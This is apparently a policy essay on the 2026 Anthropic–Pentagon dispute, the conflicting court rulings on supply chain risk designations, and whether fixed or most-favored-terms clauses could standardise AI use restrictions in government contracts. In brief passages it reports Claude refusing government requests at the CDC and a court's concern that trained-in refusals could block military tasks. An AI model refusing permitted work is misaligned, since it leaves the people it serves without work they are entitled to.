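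As an example of a veto, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. For an officer with minutes to act, that requirement comes close to a veto. Michael also said that a company employee had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The company could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model already in use.

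This argument is strongest against limits that vendors write. If the government put a limit into every AI contract itself, accountable officials would have chosen the rule, and no supplier could demand a stricter one as a condition of access unless the clause allowed it. A supplier might still accuse the government of breaking its own rule, but that would be a familiar kind of contract dispute.

### Why did two courts reach opposite results?

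A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier whose technology could endanger its systems. According to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), such labels had been reserved for Chinese- or Russian-owned companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. Section 3252 of the code of military law covers only the Pentagon's national security systems, while section 4713 of the procurement code, which comes from a 2018 act, covers information technology more widely. Hegseth's section 3252 letter is dated March 3. The section 4713 determination has the same date, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

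Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It had to bring its section 4713 challenge separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had barred other courts from hearing such challenges.

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

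The government's conduct weakened its case before her. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. By the end of the case, the government had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. Michael had also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract on March 4, the day after the designation, saying, "I think we are very close here."

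On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's view of the risk. He wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Section 4713 refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. That wording fits a refusal built openly into a model more easily than section 3252's does.

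The rulings are legally compatible because they concern different laws and government actions. Lin's judgment removes the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit's judgment leaves the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from subcontractors' work on them. But Lin found that the government acted to punish speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

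They also gave different weight to the technical facts. Lin discussed one incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Claude refused government requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, the incident is weak evidence about the models Anthropic builds for national security customers. But the appeals court's worry has some merit, because training can make a model refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. Pentagon testing before deployment should catch many such refusals, though probably not all.

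Both courts leave the buyer free to reject a vendor's terms. When Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She wrote in her August order that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company can also lose the right to supply other companies' Pentagon work if it refuses an essential term and its product may not perform as the military needs. A decision not to buy from a company would not normally have that effect.

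The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In the earlier payoff example, this would increase the penalty for refusing.

The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government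 had separately appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Did the government stop using Claude?

Civilian agencies moved fastest. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have made the deadline September 1.

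Lin's injunction of March 26 interrupted the ban but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its procurement, while civilian agencies could buy it again. By October, GSA was offering those agencies a discount on Claude.

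The military had trouble giving up Anthropic's models. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth announced the ban. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. The exclusion cost Anthropic military business, but the government still wanted some of its products, and a buyer can depend on a supplier for months after threatening to replace it.

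### Was this undercutting?

The case fits the prediction in several ways. Hegseth cited other vendors as a reason not to give way, rivals accepted broader terms than Anthropic would, and Anthropic lost the work. But the outcome alone cannot show that the rivals weakened their restrictions to win the contract.

xAI is a doubtful example because it may have had few restrictions to give up. According to Axios, it was the only one of the leading labs to enter the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software with a full bid, while OpenAI took a limited part that excluded drone control and target selection. A company that sees nothing wrong with a use doesn't need competitive pressure to allow it. Its offer can still put pressure on others, though, because the buyer gets a supplier that asks for less.

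OpenAI is a better test. It said it shared Anthropic's limits, yet within a day it signed wording on weapons that was weaker than the exclusion it had been seeking. It then tightened the surveillance terms in response to criticism, after it had already won the work. Altman said the original deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Chatham House. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, which a company trying to keep an advantage over Anthropic would have little reason to do. OpenAI probably accepted the weaker weapons wording under pressure to close a deal, but the evidence doesn't show how much of that pressure came from its rivals.

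Politics, rather than competition over terms, could explain part of the result. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of it. The Pentagon accepted written limits from OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic for insisting on limits. Michael's email suggests that he and Amodei had almost settled their wording by March 4. On this view, Anthropic lost more because it had argued with the administration in public than because its terms were stricter. The D.C. Circuit rejected that account of the motive. The difference in wording also partly supports the Pentagon, since OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law and Anthropic did not.

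The penalty against Anthropic also makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition. Google signed about two months after the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor. It may have signed because it feared losing the contract to OpenAI or because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic. A standard clause that restricted every vendor's contract equally would address the fear of losing to a competitor, but it would address the fear of punishment only if vendors didn't have to fight for the clause themselves.

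Anthropic's losses are uncertain too. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then. Chatham House noted that more people downloaded Claude after the refusal. If other customers reward a company for keeping its restrictions, their business can offset some of the lost government sales, which gives the company less reason to drop the restrictions.

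The most useful missing evidence is in the classified-network agreements that The Intercept is still seeking. If Google's and xAI's agreements match OpenAI's March surveillance terms, public criticism of one company raised the standard for its rivals. If they contain no such limits, the Pentagon already has suppliers that demand fewer limits on surveillance than OpenAI, and it can use them as leverage when OpenAI's contract is up for renewal.

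## Would a most-favored-terms clause work better than a fixed clause?

The Pentagon's suppliers negotiated separately, and none of them could be sure what the others had signed. A fixed clause would address this by putting the same words in every contract. A most-favored-terms clause leaves the wording to negotiation and promises only that one party will get terms at least as good as those given to others in a comparable position. This looks easier to achieve because nobody has to agree on the restriction in advance. Companies and governments have long made similar promises about prices, though GSA has just abandoned one of its own.

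### How does the promise work for prices?

A seller offering most-favored-customer pricing promises a buyer that no comparable customer will get a better price. GSA's version, the Price Reductions Clause, preserves an agreed gap between the government's price and a benchmark customer's price. Under the May 2019 text in GSA's *Price Reductions* (2026), the contracting officer and the vendor agree before the award on the benchmark customer, or category of customers, and on how the two prices will relate. The vendor must maintain that relationship for the whole contract.

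Suppose the benchmark is a software vendor's corporate customers, who pay $100 per user while GSA pays $90. If the vendor cuts the corporate price to $80, GSA's price has to fall to $72 to stay 10% lower. The vendor must report the cut within 15 days, and agencies get their lower price for the same period that corporate customers get theirs.

The clause also covers more than prices. A vendor owes a price reduction if it grants "more favorable discounts or terms and conditions" than its price list showed, and GSA's *MAS price reductions* (2026), part of the agency's acquisition manual, refers to a "term and condition relationship" that the vendor must maintain. American procurement therefore has some precedent for comparing contract terms. But the government receives only a lower price, not the better term. Sales to federal agencies are also exempt, so a discount for the Pentagon does not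 entitle the VA to a reduction. An AI clause with the same exemption would not cover the permissions that vendors give to the military.

Contractors disliked the clause. According to Venable's *GSA Schedule Contractors Take Note* (2025), a salesperson's one-time discount to a benchmark customer could arguably trigger millions of dollars in reductions on later orders. GSA came to worry that the clause kept companies out of the schedule program. In April 2026 it issued new schedule terms that end the automatic reductions. The replacement clause lets a vendor offer a price cut, or GSA request one, at any time. The old clause still binds each vendor until that vendor's changeover takes effect. The VA runs some schedule contracts itself, and McRitchie, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Goodbye PRC, Hello TDR*, saw no sign that the change would extend to those contracts.

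Vendors now send GSA monthly data on what agencies paid, which replaces the old promise. When GSA first adopted this approach, it said it would check whether a vendor's price was competitive with other vendors' prices, rather than try to secure that vendor's best price for the life of the contract.

### Which way would the promise run for AI?

Either the government or the vendors could make the promise in a most-favored-terms clause on use restrictions. In a vendor-held version, the government promises to extend any stronger restriction it grants one vendor to all the others. If it accepts a ban on domestic surveillance in one company's contract, it must add the ban to the other companies' contracts too.

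When the government holds a most-favored-terms clause, the vendor promises to give it any looser term that another customer gets. For example, Anthropic's looser usage policy for defense and intelligence agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis. If the VA had held such a clause, and the clause counted other agencies as customers, the VA could have claimed the same permission.

A most-favored-terms clause spreads restrictions if vendors hold it and permissions if the government holds it. Either version also discourages the concessions it would spread, because the party making one has to repeat it for everyone else.

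| | Vendor-held | Government-held |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | The government | The vendor |
| What sets it off | The government grants one vendor a stronger restriction | The vendor gives another customer a looser term |
| What spreads | The restriction | The permission |
| What becomes harder to get in the first place | A restriction | A permission |

The vendor-held version also has to be automatic. If each vendor could choose whether to adopt the stronger restriction, a company hoping to win business would decline it, and undercutting would continue.

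### How could the vendor-held version backfire?

Suppose four vendors supply an agency, and one of them insists on a ban on domestic surveillance. Accepting the ban in one contract means giving up uses worth 10 to the agency, and keeping the vendor is worth 25. Without a most-favored promise, the agency gains 15 by agreeing, so it agrees. With the promise, which is meant to spread the restriction, the ban would enter all four contracts and the agency would give up uses worth 40. It would lose 15 by agreeing, so it refuses. The vendor then has to drop its demand or leave, and either way none of the contracts includes the ban.

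With these invented numbers, the agency would still agree if the promise covered two vendors, where it would lose 20, but not if it covered three. It would also agree if two of the four vendors would leave without the ban and each is worth 25, because it would lose 50 by refusing and 40 by agreeing. The promise therefore helps a group of vendors that want the same restriction but hurts a company that is alone in wanting one, as Anthropic was in February 2026.

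A constant cost of 10 per vendor is probably unrealistic. An agency that accepts the ban from one company can send its surveillance work to the other three, so the first ban may cost it almost nothing. Accepting the fourth ban would cost it far more, because no supplier would be left to do the work. Uneven costs make the backfire more likely, since the agency would accept a single ban for much less than 25 but might value the surveillance at far more than 40.

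It also means outsiders lose less from the backfire than the example suggests. One company's ban does little to protect the people under surveillance if three other companies will do the work, unless the restricted model is much better than the rest. The company that wanted the ban loses the most, because it could otherwise have kept both its principles and its contract.

The agency would lose the same 40 under a fixed clause covering the same four vendors, but different people would weigh that loss. Under the vendor-held promise, an official negotiating a contract compares 40 with the loss of one supplier. Department leaders or Congress, when writing a fixed clause, could also consider the harm to outsiders and the risk of losing in court. They might still decide against the clause. But a fixed clause restricts every vendor's contract from the start, while a most-favored promise has no effect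 until one vendor wins a restriction that can be extended to the others.

### What have economists found?

Economists have long suspected that most-favored-customer promises keep prices up, even though they sound good for buyers. *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion* (Cooper, 1986) explains why, using a mathematical model of two firms that set prices over time. Either firm can promise to refund its current customers the difference if it later lowers its price.

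Suppose a firm has sold 100 units at $10 each and could win 20 new customers by cutting its price to $9. If a unit costs $5 to make, the new sales add $80 of profit. The cut is worth making unless the firm has made the promise, in which case it owes $1 to each of its 100 earlier customers and ends up $20 worse off. Its rival then has less reason to expect a price cut and can keep its own price high. In Cooper's model, both firms can charge more and earn more, so at least one of them chooses to make the promise.

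The size of this effect depends on the form of the promise. In *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses*, Schnitzer (1994) compared a most-favored-customer clause with a "meet or release" clause, under which a seller must match a rival's lower price or let the customer go. In a two-firm model with new buyers arriving each period, the meet-or-release clause had more potential to restrain competition.

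The best-known evidence from a real market concerns Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In 1991 a most-favored-customer rule began to govern what Medicaid paid for drugs. *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (Scott Morton, 1997) found that prices of branded drugs facing generic competition rose by 4% on average, while prices of those still under patent showed no significant increase. Makers of generics also raised their prices more in markets with fewer competitors. This fits Cooper's explanation, since a patented drug with no direct rival has less price competition to soften.

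More recently, Feng, Hwang and Maini measured the effect on other buyers in *Profiting from Most-Favored-Customer Procurement Rules* (2023). They studied a 2010 reform that raised the minimum rebate drug companies owed Medicaid. By comparing changes over time between more and less affected groups (a difference-in-difference design), they found that the reform cut drug spending outside Medicaid by 2.5%. Their explanation is that, with a bigger guaranteed rebate, a discount to another buyer was less likely to trigger the most-favored rule and force a further cut for Medicaid, so companies could discount more freely. They estimated that abolishing the rule would have lowered other buyers' spending in 2010 by another 3.5%, though Medicaid would probably have paid more.

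### What have antitrust enforcers done about these clauses?

Enforcers have challenged most-favored clauses when a powerful company benefited from them. In 2010 the Justice Department and the state of Michigan sued the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan over its contracts with hospitals. Some contracts required a hospital to charge competing insurers at least as much as it charged Blue Cross, and others required the hospital to charge them more. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, reports that some insurers paid as much as 39% more as a result. Blue Cross often agreed to pay hospitals more itself, partly to obtain these clauses.

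The court let the case proceed in August 2011, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Court Explains Denial of Motion to Dismiss* (2011), but never decided whether the clauses were illegal. Michigan banned them from health insurers' contracts in 2013, and the government dropped the suit. In a related case brought by the city of Pontiac, a judge refused to treat the clauses as illegal per se (regardless of their effects) because the agreements were between a buyer and its suppliers rather than between competitors, according to Mondaq.

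The District of Columbia's attorney general accused Amazon of using price parity clauses, another name for most-favored clauses, to set an artificially high floor on prices, according to Linklaters. California sued Amazon in 2022 over practices that the state says raise prices both on and off the site. In April 2026 a judge refused to rule for Amazon before trial on a key part of its defense, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026). The trial was due in January 2027, but the judge has since called that date unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

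### What carries over from prices to restrictions?

Cooper's basic mechanism also applies to AI, because it depends only on having to repeat a concession. An AI vendor that drops a restriction to win a customer is like a seller that cuts its price. If the government held the clause, the vendor would have to drop the restriction for the government too. The clause would therefore spread permissions, but it could also discourage vendors from granting them. In that case, the weaker competition that harms drug buyers would help at least the outsiders who would suffer from the forbidden use.

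Suppose a vendor can gain 50 in sales by dropping a restriction for the Pentagon, and the harm to its reputation and staff morale is equivalent to losing 30. It drops the restriction. Now suppose the vendor has promised the government most-favored terms, so it would also have to drop the restriction for three civilian agencies that are already its customers. If each agency adds 10 to the harm, the total is 60 and the vendor refuses.

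Unlike a refund, though, a permission costs no money to copy. Most of the damage to a company's reputation probably comes with its first controversial deal. If each civilian agency adds only 2 to the vendor's loss, the total is 36 and the vendor goes ahead. Three agencies then get a permission they may never have asked for. A vendor that sees nothing wrong with the use loses nothing, so the promise would not deter it. The government-held version therefore seems more likely to spread permissions than to prevent them.

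A most-favored-terms clause for AI may also harm other buyers. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that drug companies denied discounts to other customers because Medicaid would have claimed the same discounts. An AI company might similarly refuse to let a security firm test attack code on the firm's own systems if a government agency could then demand the same permission for operations against other people.

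None of this research tests the vendor-held version directly, since the seller is always the one bound to repeat its concessions. The backfire example extends the same reasoning to a buyer. A government might be less calculating than a drug company, and its officials might accept a restriction they believed in regardless of the consequences. The Medicaid effects were also modest. The 4% price increase shows that companies respond to these incentives, but many drug companies presumably kept giving discounts.

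Scott Morton's split between branded drugs suggests that an AI clause would mainly affect vendors that an agency could easily replace, which also have the strongest reason to undercut others. A vendor whose model has no close substitute can keep its restrictions without the clause.

### Did the Pentagon offer OpenAI's terms to everyone?

In a statement of February 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had asked the Pentagon to make their agreement available to all AI companies, and had specifically asked the government to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. Altman had made the request public when he announced the deal, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He later described it more strongly, writing in answers on X that OpenAI had "negotiated to make sure similar terms would be offered" to the other labs, as reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon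 deal*.

The two descriptions differ. Asking for the "same terms" leaves the Pentagon free to refuse, whereas negotiating to "make sure" of "similar terms" suggests the Pentagon made some kind of commitment. The contract text OpenAI has published contains no such commitment. The request was probably informal, and other companies could not have enforced it.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon was already offering several companies much the same wording. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that xAI and OpenAI had accepted terms that cited existing legal authorities and included agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* cited a person familiar with the talks, who said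 that the Pentagon's offer to Anthropic that week used some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy.

The terms then seem to have diverged. OpenAI got its stricter surveillance wording on March 2 and said it hoped this would "help create a pathway for other labs". No public document shows that another company received the same wording. Google's looser agreement followed in April. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

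By May, seven companies had agreements permitting "lawful operational use", a phrase that The Next Web interprets as a deliberate replacement for the restrictions Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every company OpenAI's whole package, including the limits, but the only shared term the Pentagon announced was this permission, which it had wanted itself.

Google's deal does not prove that the Pentagon ignored OpenAI's request, because the department may have offered Google the stricter wording and Google may have declined it to be the more accommodating supplier. An offer of equal terms cannot stop undercutting if companies are free to decline it. A binding and automatic promise would have removed that choice, but it might also have kept OpenAI from getting its March additions. The Pentagon granted them to one company facing a public backlash, and it would have had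 more reason to refuse if the same sentences had to go into xAI's contract and, later, Google's.

### Could anyone tell which terms are better?

A most-favored-terms clause requires someone to compare contracts, which is hard because much of the military's AI work is classified. A vendor can't claim a rival's restriction without knowing it exists. Even OpenAI's employees didn't fully know the terms of their company's deal. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them joined outside analysts in calling for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned staff.

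The old Price Reductions Clause avoided a similar problem by making the vendor report its own discounts. In the vendor-held version, the government would have to tell every vendor about a restriction it had granted to one. It could do this without revealing much about military operations, because a sentence banning domestic surveillance need not be secret even if the work is. An official with the right clearances could also compare the contracts and certify that they match, but vendors would have to trust that official, and after the events of February some might not.

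OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials. Members could compare terms there, though OpenAI described the group's purpose as discussing new capabilities, privacy and national security. For unclassified contracts, GSA could collect use restrictions as it now collects prices. A public list would help vendors learn what restrictions they could ask for, but it would also show every agency which company asks for the least.

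Differences between products cause more trouble. OpenAI's cloud-only deal relies on filters that the company runs, but the Pentagon also buys from Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI. If the Pentagon ran a downloaded Reflection model on its own computers, a term requiring the vendor to run the filters could not apply. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services that run other companies' models, so it is unclear whether a restriction on a model should bind them, the model's developer or both. The Price Reductions Clause handled differences among customers by having the two sides agree on a benchmark category in advance. An AI clause could likewise cover only one category, such as general-purpose models that the vendor hosts, but agencies could then seek looser terms for products just outside that category.

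The hardest problem is deciding which terms are "more protective", because there is no single scale for comparing them. Anthropic's original terms were stricter on weapons, but OpenAI has more technical control over its system. OpenAI also names a third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the March 2 wording a significant improvement on surveillance but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. Someone who worries mainly about surveillance could reasonably rank these contracts differently from someone who worries mainly about weapons.

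One way around this is to compare contracts term by term and give every vendor the strictest version of each term. That produces a contract stricter than any the government agreed to. Suppose one vendor wins a ban on surveillance and another wins a ban on autonomous weapons, and each ban reduces a contract's value to the agency by 10. The agency has accepted a total loss of 20, but under a term-by-term promise both vendors get both bans, and the loss doubles to 40. With four vendors and the same two bans it would be 80, and the agency would have still more reason to refuse the first request. Comparing whole contracts avoids this, but then the parties would have to argue about which contract is stricter overall, and there may be no answer.

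A fixed clause requires much less comparison of terms than a most-favored-terms clause, because anyone allowed to read a contract can check whether it contains the required words. Because products differ, the drafters still have to decide what those words mean for a downloaded model or a cloud provider. But they can do that once, in public, instead of having a separate argument each time a vendor signs a new agreement.

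### Could the promise protect a fixed clause from waivers?

A most-favored promise is better suited to waivers of a fixed clause. The government would promise that releasing one vendor from the clause releases all of them. Because all the contracts would begin with the same words, it would be easy to see when a waiver had loosened one.

In the earlier two-company example, a company earned 70 if it alone dropped its restrictions, 50 if both companies kept theirs and 20 if both dropped them. If any waiver it received would immediately extend to its rival, a company could expect 20 instead of 70, so it would do better not to ask for one. Cooper's mechanism discourages price cuts in the same way.

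A most-favored-terms clause would not deter a company that has no objection to unrestricted use. Such a company earns 50 whether both companies keep their restrictions or both drop them, so it loses nothing by requesting a waiver that the agency would like to grant. That waiver would release every other vendor. If even one supplier is likely to behave this way, the contracting officer should not have the power to grant waivers, and the clause could require the head of the agency to approve each one.

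## Who can write a standard clause, and what have agencies written so far?

A fixed clause works only if contracting officers have to use it, so someone with authority over them must write it. In the US government, that could be Congress, the president, the council in charge of the FAR or a single agency. These routes differ in how long they take and how easily somebody can reverse the result.

| Route | Who decides | Typical speed | Who can undo it |
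|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | A year or more | Congress, by passing another statute |
| Executive order | The president | Days to sign, about a month to reach contracts | The same president or a later one, in a day |
| FAR rule | The FAR Council (the Pentagon, GSA, NASA and a White House procurement office) | A year or more, with public comment | The council, by another rule |
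| Agency supplement (GSAR, DFARS) | The agency | Many months, with public comment | The agency, by another rule |
| Class deviation | A senior official in the agency | Days or weeks | The agency, by rescinding it |

An executive order can put a clause into contracts quickly. On March 26, 2026, President Trump signed one about contractors' diversity programs. GSA (2026) then told its contracting officers to start putting the resulting clause into most open solicitations on April 27, and contractors have to pass it on to their subcontractors. A president who wanted a ban on domestic surveillance in every AI contract could add it the same way, and a successor could remove it just as fast.

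Rulemaking takes longer because federal law generally requires an agency to publish a significant procurement rule for comment before finalizing it. A class deviation avoids most of that delay. Deviations were originally for exceptions, but since 2025 agencies have used them to replace the whole FAR. After an executive order called for a simpler FAR, the FAR Council told agencies to issue their own deviations within 30 days of seeing each rewritten part, according to the Department of Commerce (2025). The department's memo covered parts 1 through 53 and rescinded 14 of its earlier memos. Formal rulemaking came later, starting with four proposed rules, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

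GSA has rewritten its own supplement in the same way. Koses (2026), the agency's senior procurement executive, explained the procedure to its contracting staff in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Contracting officers may use a deviation at once, and must use it from its effective date until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. They may also add the new text to an existing contract if the vendor gets something in return ("appropriate consideration"). Koses did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new rules, and suggested using AI tools to find the changes.

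GSA changes schedule contracts in bulk through what it calls a mass modification. Inside Government Contracts explains that the procedure keeps terms consistent among vendors that signed at different times. A use restriction would need the same consistency.

A deviation can also remove a duty. The Pentagon used one, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), to carry out a July 2026 suspension of one phase of a cybersecurity program. A deviation is probably the fastest way to get a use restriction into contracts, but vendors could not count on it lasting. If they expected the restriction to disappear within a year, each would have a reason to prepare to sell without it.

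The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can steer agencies without writing a clause itself. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, which replaced Biden administration memoranda from the year before. M-25-21 requires an agency to assess the likely impact of "high-impact" AI before using it and to ensure that people can oversee it. But the memorandum does not cover national security systems, an agency's chief AI officer can waive its requirements, and a vendor cannot enforce it as a contract term. A standard clause could turn some of these internal rules into promises to a supplier.

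### What if an official leaves the clause out?

Courts sometimes read a missing clause into a contract. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had canceled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and the contractor sought its expected profits. Procurement regulations required a clause that let the government end the contract for its own convenience without paying such profits, but the Army had left it out. The Court of Claims applied the clause anyway. Judges have since limited this rule, the Christian doctrine, to clauses that a regulation makes mandatory and that express a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. In 2018 a federal appeals court used the doctrine to read a bond requirement for construction contractors into two Army contracts that lacked it.

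The doctrine would give an AI use restriction only limited protection. A FAR rule could make the restriction mandatory, but a clause written last year is not deeply ingrained, so a vendor would have to persuade a judge that the clause was significant enough. An act of Congress supporting the clause would help. A class deviation would probably help much less, because the doctrine depends on regulations with the force of law, and a memo signed by one official may not qualify. An agency with permission to omit the clause would also have a good defense, since it would have broken no rule. The doctrine would hardly apply to the Pentagon's other transaction agreements, which are outside the FAR.

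The Christian doctrine has mostly helped the government against contractors. If a contract left out a limit on the government, the vendor would have to invoke the doctrine against the government to have the limit read in. A vendor that won the contract by agreeing to leave the limit out would not want to do that.

### How far does the government's buying power reach?

Contractors and states have often challenged presidents for using contracts to regulate companies. Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set purchasing policy in the interest of economy and efficiency. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit reviewed an order President Carter had issued to slow inflation, which required companies with large federal contracts to follow wage and price guidelines that were voluntary for everyone else. Labor unions objected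 that Congress had never authorized wage controls. The court upheld the order because restraint by contractors could lower what the government paid, but it stressed that such orders must be closely linked to savings in procurement.

In 1996, however, the same court ruled against President Clinton, who had barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The judges decided in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* that the ban was labor regulation and conflicted with a federal law giving employers the right to hire replacements.

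In September 2021 President Biden required contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, reasoning that fewer absences would make the contractors more efficient. Appeals courts in Atlanta, Cincinnati and New Orleans ruled against the mandate. Broadly, they held that the 1949 act was about how the government buys things and did not let a president manage the health of everyone working for a supplier. An appeals court in San Francisco disagreed in 2023. Biden ended the mandate that May, before the Supreme Court settled the question.

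These cases matter much more for duties on the vendor than for limits on the buyer. If the VA promises in a contract not to profile veterans with AI, the promise restricts the VA, and no company has to change how it treats its workers or its other customers. Presidents also have ample authority to tell civilian agencies how to use their own software. The legal risk would grow if the clause required a company to impose the restriction on private customers too.

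The rules for commercial purchasing also constrain drafters. Tillipman (2026) explains in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that these rules limit terms that depart from customary commercial practice unless a statute requires them or an official approves a waiver. This should favor a clause that restricts use, since AI companies already restrict how ordinary customers use their models. A license that sets those restrictions aside is harder to describe as customary commercial practice.

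### GSA's first draft

GSA nevertheless began with such a license. Its draft of March 6, 2026 (GSAR 552.239-7001) gave the government an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft also banned policy-based refusals and gave the clause precedence over vendors' own terms, even terms the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. Baker Botts listed overriding vendor safety policies among the draft's four most important effects.

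Parts of the draft carried out instructions from the White House. GSA turned M-25-22's preference for American AI into a ban on foreign systems. The requirement that models be neutral and nonpartisan followed Trump's 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and a later OMB memorandum, M-26-04. GSA cited no order or memorandum for the lawful-purpose license or the ban on refusals, but both resemble Hegseth's January instruction to the Pentagon.

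Tillipman objected that GSA had treated all refusals alike. A company may block a topic to protect its reputation, and removing that block does not make the model's answers worse. It may also block medical or legal questions because it expects the model to give confident wrong answers. Under the March draft, a vendor would have had to stop blocking such questions while trying to keep the model truthful. GSA did not specify who would bear the loss if an agency then relied on a wrong answer. The ban covered every kind of AI system, so it might also have applied to safety limits engineers had put on image recognition or autonomous machines.

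The draft would have made unrestricted use the default, but not compulsory in every order. A short paragraph at the end let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the license terms when the agency placed an order, including the lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals. For example, a developer that cared enough about profiling could have asked the VA to put its restriction back.

Under that default, a rival could easily have undercut the cautious developer. The developer would have had to ask the VA for an exception, while the rival could have won the order by accepting the standard text. Tillipman expected most agencies to take the standard terms instead of negotiating, so in practice the draft would have removed nearly all contractual restrictions on civilian use.

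### Who objected, and to what?

GSA released the draft alongside a planned update of its schedule contracts, Refresh 31, and gave vendors two weeks to comment. After complaints, it postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline to April 3.

Much of the industry's criticism concerned cost and liability. The contractors' coalition CGP (2026) wanted the clause to cover only AI that a company sells as a priced product on its schedule contract. Its proposal would have exempted AI features in ordinary office tools and AI that helps a contractor's staff without producing the final result. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, objected to both the March draft and the one that followed. It argued that the terms interfered with contractors' intellectual property and that the neutrality principles were infeasible. BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop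 models, because a company that only provides access to someone else's model would probably be unable to comply.

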